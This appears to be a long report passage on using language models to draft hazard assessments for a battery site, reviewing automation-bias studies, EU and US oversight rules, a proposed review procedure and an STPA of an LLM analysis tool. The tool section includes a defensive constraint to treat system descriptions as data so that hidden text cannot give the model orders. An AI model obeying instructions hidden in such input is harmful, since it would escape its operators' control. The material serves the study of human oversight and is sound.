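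If the battery site's officer asked for an exercise without specifying the accident, a model would probably write about a fire and toxic smoke, which firefighters already expect. The officer would have to ask for the less obvious accident, an explosion caused by switching off the fans. The model could then add the phone calls, conflicting reports and worried parents that make an exercise realistic. An engineer would still need to check the physics, because if the scenario has the gas rising when it should sink, firefighters will practise standing in the wrong place.

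Exercises could also help measure whether a model improves a plan. Real disasters are too rare and too varied to compare easily, but two similar fire crews could respond to the same invented accident, one using a plan written by staff and the other using a plan drafted by a model and reviewed by staff. Observers who didn't know which crew had which plan could record how long each took to evacuate a school and what it overlooked. Someone who had seen neither plan would have to write the scenario, because the model that drafted one of the plans would be likely to choose hazards that its plan already covered.

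## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Suppose a language model drafts the hazard list for the battery site and an engineer reviews it before the council sees it. The engineer might accept a false entry or miss a hazard that the draft leaves out. Either mistake is automation bias if the engineer would have done better without the draft. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Mosier and colleagues named the bias and called the first kind of mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

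### A list that looks clean

Omissions usually matter more than false hazards in a hazard assessment, because a missed hazard is left out of every later stage. A false hazard wastes time and perhaps the money spent on a safeguard.

Suppose the site has 40 real hazards, and the draft lists 32 of them plus 6 false ones. The engineer removes 90% of the false entries and finds 25% of the 8 missing hazards, both of which are rates invented for this example.

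| | Draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards listed | 32 | 34 |
| False entries (average) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Share of entries that are real | 84% | 98% |
| Real hazards missing | 8 | 6 |

The revised list still omits six hazards, or 15% of the total. A councillor who checked every entry would find almost nothing wrong, and might reasonably trust the list more than the draft.

The example also assumes that the engineer never deletes a real hazard. If the engineer wrongly deleted 2 of the 32 because they seemed far-fetched, the review would not improve coverage.

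### What people miss in an incomplete list

An experiment that predates language models found that people overlook gaps in lists. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a diagram of the reasons why a car fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics divided 100 imagined breakdowns among seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Another group saw the same tree with three of the branches removed. This second group should have assigned the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they were fairly insensitive to the omission. Inexperience can't explain this, since starting cars is part of a mechanic's job.

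A model's output can also direct where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers looked for faults in computer programs, with or without a review written by a language model. Those who started from the model's review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They found more minor faults than developers working without it, but did not find more of the serious ones. A hazard reviewer might similarly improve a model's entries about fire and smoke without considering a hazard it left out, such as the fans.

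*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model-written drafts, which found six omissions and one invented detail. Six physicians had written notes on the same patients by hand, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same item as the draft, so most of the omitted items were probably unimportant. The invented detail was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

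Other omissions are serious but visible only to someone who knows what to ask. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' accounts, describes a well-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs without explaining why they were chosen. The clinician who received it needed to know whether the patient had had a seizure. A reader who didn't know that one of the drugs treats seizures would probably not have noticed the omission.

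### Threat analysts and military cadets

No published trial appears to have given safety analysts a flawed hazard assessment written by a model and counted the errors they missed. The same may be true for intelligence analysts. The closest experiment is a pilot that Mbaka and Tuma reported in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). They trained 41 master's students for four and a half hours, then asked them to judge 20 security threats to two software systems, of which ten were real and ten were bogus. Each student could consult GPT-3.5, a diagram of how data move through the system, both, or neither.

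The table gives the average results. The last column adds the real threats that students accepted to the bogus ones they rejected.

| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The model made students more willing to accept threats as real but hardly any better at telling real threats from bogus ones. Students with both the model and the diagram did little better than a coin toss, which would average 10 correct verdicts. Every student with access to the model took its first answer.

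Each group had about ten students, so chance could explain much of the difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and only 2 of the 21 students who used it had hands-on security experience. The experiment supplied all the threats, so it couldn't measure whether students would notice a missing one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public responded to advice from an AI system. Following wrong advice was uncommon (9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other), and both groups more often ignored correct advice. An engineer who deletes a real but unfamiliar hazard from a model's list makes the same mistake. This experiment could not test whether reviewers notice omissions either, because participants always saw a suggestion before they could correct anything.

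### People and AI compared with either alone

A reviewer's work is worth paying for if the reviewer and the model together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

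g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

In one of the experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People improved with the AI's help, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people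 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

Most of those systems were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the negative figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

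Both analyses set a strict standard because they identify the better performer from the scores, whereas the council has to choose between an engineer, a model and a combination before it knows which does best. Results also varied too widely between experiments for either average to predict how a review of one battery site would go.

The type of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combinations performed worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but not when they produced open-ended content (0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). A hazard review involves both types of task, since reviewers choose whether to strike out entries and also add missing hazards, which is closer to open-ended writing.

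### Physicians with deliberately flawed advice

Physicians are the best-studied professionals in trials of flawed language-model advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

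Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole drop came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

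The trial found that physicians did worse with bad AI advice than with good advice. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none, the comparison needed to establish automation bias in the strict sense. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals made that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

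In one experiment, physicians evidently made little use of a model that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

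In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice changed their answer on whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The paper reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate for misleading advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

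### Errors that reviewers caught

Human review can also remove most of the errors in a draft. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually caught these, and together they produced fewer errors overall. The 6.5% can include only fabrications that a cardiologist recognised, so any that they all missed are absent from both that figure and the rate at which cardiologists caught them.

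*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of physicians who had not. The researchers had not planted errors, so the trial can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

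The setting may partly explain why these results differ from the more alarming ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the AI's advice. When specialists did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. Cardiologists reviewing a case know the subject and have the patient's results in front of them, but the engineer may have neither advantage with the new battery cells.

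### What researchers have tried as remedies

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. That supports Siddique's proposal that engineers finish their own hazard list before they see the model's. If an engineer working alone would find 60% of the site's hazards (an invented figure), including 60% of the eight the model missed, the combined list would omit about three hazards instead of six (8 × 0.4 = 3.2). Nobody appears to have tested this order of work on hazard lists, but the finding that developers searched mainly where the model pointed is a good reason to try it.

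Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, found that a different kind of signal helped. Three of ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average of three different language models' ratings. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

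The interval includes very small benefits, and the trial can't show whether the test score or the traffic light produced any benefit. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may spot these more easily than mistakes that all the models share, such as the misread ransom question. The traffic light rates only entries on the list, so it can turn red beside a false entry about the sprinklers but can't flag a hazard that is missing.

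Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but they caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible. "Gas collects here because the fans are off and the vents are shut" is a useful explanation if an engineer can look up the fan controls and the vents on a drawing. "Cells of this type rarely vent gas" is less useful, because checking it could require a new fire test.

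Reviewers could also be required to give their own reasons. Mbaka and Tuma required a short justification for every threat that a student accepted, yet students who had the model still accepted many bogus ones. Every group had to give these justifications, so the pilot doesn't show whether the requirement helped. Students also didn't have to justify rejecting a threat. A hazard reviewer would need to justify deletions, and perhaps explain why a part of the plant has no entries.

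A second reviewer would help most if the two reviewers missed different things. If each independently found 25% of the eight missing hazards, an average of 4.5 would remain (8 × 0.75 × 0.75), compared with six after one review. If both found the same two, six would still remain. The second reviewer should probably not see the first one's verdict, because people can follow other people's mistakes as readily as a machine's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports an experiment in which clinicians given wrong advice were equally accurate whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Direct evidence on second reviewers of model-written assessments is hard to find.

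The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to automation bias after training in AI. The training may have prevented some errors, but the trial could not test this because every participant had taken the course. There is clearer evidence that experience in the subject helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias, though the sample was too small to say by how much.

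### When the threat is new to the reviewer too

An experiment on mammograms gives some idea of how much experience protects a reviewer from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

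| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the groups performed almost the same, so their work on those images would not have shown which radiologists could resist a bad suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary practice.

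For a novel threat, even a senior engineer may be closer to the inexperienced group. Twenty years with older cells would help the engineer check the site's wiring, sprinklers and layout, but could also make roof vents seem right when the new cells' gas is heavier than air. The model may have learned to favor roof vents from the same kind of source. The engineer would then agree with its draft, and the review would increase confidence in the draft without testing whether roof vents suit the new cells.

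The council could reduce this problem by assigning each reviewer the parts they can verify. The site engineer could trace each safeguard to a drawing, the manufacturer's chemist could check how the new cells release gas, and a firefighter could go through what the crew would do on arrival. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and it concerns dividing work between people and AI rather than among reviewers.

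The safety officer could also measure how many errors the reviewers catch instead of relying on invented rates. Someone would tell the engineers that some drafts will contain planted errors, then give them a thorough analysis of an older battery site, presented as a model's draft, with eight hazards deleted and six false ones added. If the engineers restored only two of the eight, the officer should not treat their approval as evidence that a list is complete. They would probably find fewer missing hazards on the new site, because engineers already know the hazards deleted from the old one.

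## Rules and procedures for human review

Once the safety officer knows how many planted errors the engineers miss, the council still has to decide who signs the assessment of the battery site, what powers that person has, and which checks must come first. AI laws settle little of this because they mostly don't cover a tool that only drafts a hazard assessment. An older law on chemical plants settles more, although it predates language models by about 30 years.

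### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its heaviest duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
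- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, but the trial in Pakistan of physicians trained to use AI suggests that being aware of it may not be enough. The power to override applies only to what a system has produced, so if a draft leaves out the explosion caused by switching off the fans, the reviewer has no entry to override. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, and even then it allows exceptions.

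Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for a list of sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, a year later than before. Lawmakers postponed the dates because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, according to the amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

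### Whether the Act covers a drafting tool

A tool that only drafts hazard assessments will usually fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6* describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment before sale. It can also serve one of the listed uses, which include safety components used to run water, gas and electricity supplies. A model that writes a hazard list on the officer's laptop is not part of the battery containers and doesn't help to run the grid.

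The amendment leaves some doubt, because a system has a safety function if its provider (the company that develops it) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which is arguably the whole purpose of a hazard assessment. However, the same passage excludes systems intended solely to assist users. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, likewise reports that merely supportive or informational systems are excluded.

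The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that are hard to reconcile. It excludes from the high-risk class a system that warns grid operators of a coming outage, because the system is only one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself. But it includes a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water, although that system also only predicts. Both systems work while the infrastructure is running, so an assessment written before the site is built is further from the high-risk class than either. The examples are based on draft guidelines and could change.

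Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends more on what the provider intends it for than on how much a person checks it. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a software company's blog post, quotes the listed high-risk use that covers evaluating emergency calls and deciding who gets help first. A model that ranks calls about a battery fire would therefore be high-risk, while one that drafts the fire brigade's plan probably would not. Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, so a company can't avoid it by promising that an engineer will review the tool's output.

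Systems that serve a listed use are exempt if they only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. A provider could try to claim this exemption for a drafting tool, but a first hazard list is hard to describe as preparatory when every later stage depends on it.

One duty does apply to a European council that uses an ordinary chatbot. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the level of risk. Until July 2026 they had a stronger duty, to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. A training session would probably count as such a measure, but the duty does not require anyone to check the hazard list.

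### Federal agencies and chemical plants in the United States

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines an AI use as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For such uses, federal agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The deadline for putting these practices in place was April 2026. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, and the budget office can replace it in turn without a vote in Congress.

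Because of the words "principal basis", human work can affect whether the American rule applies to a hazard assessment. If an agency's engineers write their own analysis and use a model to look for gaps, the model's output is probably not the principal basis for the decision. If they sign the model's list after a few edits, it may well be. The European draft guidelines treat human work differently. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, so it wouldn't have covered the emergency manager in Alabama who published the faulty storm graphic.

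The US rule on process safety management, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, is much more specific about who does the analysis. It applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. The employer must have a team carry out a process hazard analysis, using HAZOP or another accepted method. The team needs expertise in engineering and in operating the process, and must include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one member who knows the method. The employer has to resolve the team's recommendations, keep the records for the life of the process, and have a qualified team update the analysis at least every five years.

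A language model can't fill any of those positions, but the rule doesn't prohibit the team from using one. The rule also doesn't specify how much of the analysis the team must do itself, so a company might argue that a team performed the analysis by reading and signing a model's worksheet. That argument would be weak if the team couldn't explain the entries. For a new process, the harder problem may be finding an employee who has experience with it.

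This rule probably doesn't cover the battery site, because it applies to listed chemicals and large quantities of flammable gases and liquids rather than sealed cells. The council could still copy the team requirement.

### Voluntary frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, helps organisations manage the risks of the AI they build or use. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its guidance includes defining who oversees an AI system and documenting how they do it. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends the framework to fire departments choosing and deploying AI tools. The framework is useful for assigning roles, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed hazards or give a procedure for finding them.

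The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. It places no duties on a council that uses a model to assess batteries. Companies that sign the code agree to model and estimate the large-scale risks of their own systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. A developer could therefore present a panel of simulated experts as meeting the standard, and a regulator would have little basis for checking that claim.

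### From first request to signature

None of these rules describes how to review a model's hazard assessment. The procedure below, written for the battery site, combines measures that researchers or regulators have proposed or tried separately.

1. **Set the scope.** The officer decides what the assessment covers, including the school, deliveries, firefighting and the removal of burnt cells. Engineers draw the control diagram.
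2. **Write a human list first.** The engineers list hazards and save a dated copy before anyone opens the model's list.
3. **Attach sources.** The officer supplies the few documents that matter, such as the fire test of the exact cell. The model must cite a passage for each factual claim and leave a blank where there is none.
4. **Use a second model family.** The officer sends the same request to a model from another company and keeps the two lists separate.
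5. **Search for omissions.** A reviewer who has not been correcting entries goes through the site part by part with the HAZOP guide words, looking only for what is missing from all three lists.
6. **Record the changes.** The file keeps each original list, and every deletion has a name and a reason beside it.
7. **Name a person who can reject it.** That person has time to read the file, can send it back or refuse to sign, and answers to someone other than the project's manager.
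8. **Set triggers for reassessment.** These include a new version of the cell, a change to the fan controls, a fire at a similar site, and a fixed date even if nothing happens.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model leaves out part of the system | Partly tested: lists were fullest when experts corrected every stage, but the study had no control group |
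| 2. Human list first | Reviewers search only where the model did | Tested on other tasks, where it reduced over-reliance |
| 3. Sources | Invented or outdated facts | Not tested as an aid to reviewers |
| 4. Second model family | Errors peculiar to one model | Partly tested: physicians did better with ratings from several models and an accuracy score |
| 5. Search for omissions | Hazards missing from every list | Not tested on drafts with known omissions |
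| 6. Recorded changes | Deletion of real hazards, and text that nobody can trace | Not tested |
| 7. Power to reject | Approval as a formality | Not tested |
| 8. Triggers | An assessment that outlives its evidence | Not tested |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Some steps could do harm if the council carried them out badly, for example by attaching a whole safety manual at step 3 or rerunning a simulated panel after every small news item at step 8.

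The human list is probably the most expensive step, because it uses the engineers' time that the model was supposed to save. With that step included, the model provides a second look rather than replacing the first. A council that can't afford an engineer's list could still ask a model for hazards, but it should treat the result as a set of questions for a consultant or the fire service, and nobody should sign it as an assessment. If there is money for an engineer but not for all eight steps, I expect the human list and the search for omissions to be the best use of the engineer's time, because they are meant to find hazards missing from the model's list.

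### An STPA of the analysis tool

Software can enforce parts of this procedure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Iowa State University, describes an STPA tool built on language models and applies STPA to the tool itself. The researchers asked how each controller's actions could be unsafe. The controllers include the model, the automatic checks, the gate that releases reports and the engineer.

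Take the action of distributing a report. It is unsafe if the tool sends the report while errors are still open, because a reader may treat a failed analysis as finished. The resulting constraint is that the tool must block the report until the checks have run and found no errors. The researchers derived eight such constraints:

- log every call to the model
- save the inputs and settings of each run
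- record the exact model and version
- store fingerprints of the text by default, to protect sensitive details
- record which set of governing instructions was in force
- match the findings of different models by meaning
- release reports only after the checks
- treat the system description as data, so that text hidden in it can't give the model orders.

The gate blocks only the PDF and email versions. Engineers can always open a plain version, since they need to read a failing analysis to fix it. They can also override the gate by giving a written reason, which the tool saves. The override is sensible for an urgent threat, as long as someone later reads the reasons.

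The fourth constraint makes review harder. A fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a text, can prove that nobody has altered a saved copy, but reviewers can't use it to recover what the model said if there is no copy. Little of the material for the battery site is secret, so the council should switch on the option to keep the full text.

The tool also makes it harder for a model to skip a question. For every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, ordinary software creates an empty slot, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. If the diagram includes a smoke detector that switches off the fans, the model has to assess whether switching them off could be dangerous. But the model also proposes the control structure. If it leaves out the link between the detector and the fans, no slot appears, so a person should check the diagram first.

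In one run, eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers arrived incomplete or unreadable, and the tool marked them "not applicable". The log records the failures, but a reader of the finished table could mistake them for judgements that there is no hazard. A label such as "no answer" would be safer.

The automatic checks test form by flagging vague words such as "adequate", standards that the tool can't verify and missing confidence levels. The requirement "The roof vents shall open within 60 seconds of a gas alarm" is specific and measurable, so it could pass, even though the new cells' gas collects at ground level.

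The researchers tested the tool's instructions with 20 requests written to provoke bad analysis, such as invented standards or overconfident verdicts, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 principles specific to hazard analysis raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general list of principles for AI behaviour had almost no effect (1.05). The eight constraints on logging, release and so on made no significant difference either, which the researchers had expected because answering a single question doesn't involve logging or blocking a report. The experiment supports giving a model detailed instructions, but it can't show that logging or blocking reports makes assessments safer.

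They also checked whether models would arrive at the same eight constraints when analysing the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered three. These counts are a weak measure of how well a model understands the tool's dangers, because a program made them by searching for keywords, and in one comparison the GPT pair scored higher with no instructions (six) than with the full set (three). A more important limitation is that practising safety engineers have not yet graded any of the tool's analyses.

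### Ben Green's objection to required oversight

A well-kept record and a signature can also make a poor tool look acceptable, as Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies therefore give agencies and the public a false sense of security, let agencies adopt faulty tools, and shift the blame from the agency and the vendor to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

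This could happen at the battery site. The council announces that a qualified engineer has reviewed the assessment, so parents assume it is complete. But the engineer removed most of the false entries and found few of the missing hazards. After an explosion, the council can point to the engineer's signature, even though the council chose the tool and allowed two hours for the review.

Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and to submit this case to democratic review before using the tool. For the council, that might mean publishing the results of the planted-error test before the vote on the site.

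The results for clinical notes and cardiology suggest that people catch more errors than Green's conclusion implies. This is a fair reply to Green for errors that a reviewer can see and verify, but a much weaker one for omissions.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that it does more than catch errors, because a named reviewer gives the public someone who must explain the decision. This is worth having only if the reviewer could have refused approval. Otherwise the reviewer is like an engineer who can't delay a project but is still held responsible for the result.

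The AI Act also partly answers Green's objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a supplement, needed especially where risks persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Human review is not supposed to excuse a bad system, and under the draft guidelines it can't change a system's classification. But this answer doesn't help with a tool that only drafts hazard assessments. Such a tool usually isn't subject to the other requirements either, so the reviewer is the main safeguard and Green's objection applies most strongly.

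His remedy is hard to apply when the threat is novel, because nobody can show in advance that a tool works on a kind of hazard for which no test exists. A strict version would therefore rule out the model even where the alternative is no assessment at all. It could also push staff towards using personal accounts, as bans seem to have done in emergency management. It would be more workable to require the council to compare the reviewed draft with what its engineers produce unaided on an older site, publish both results, and say plainly how the new cells differ.
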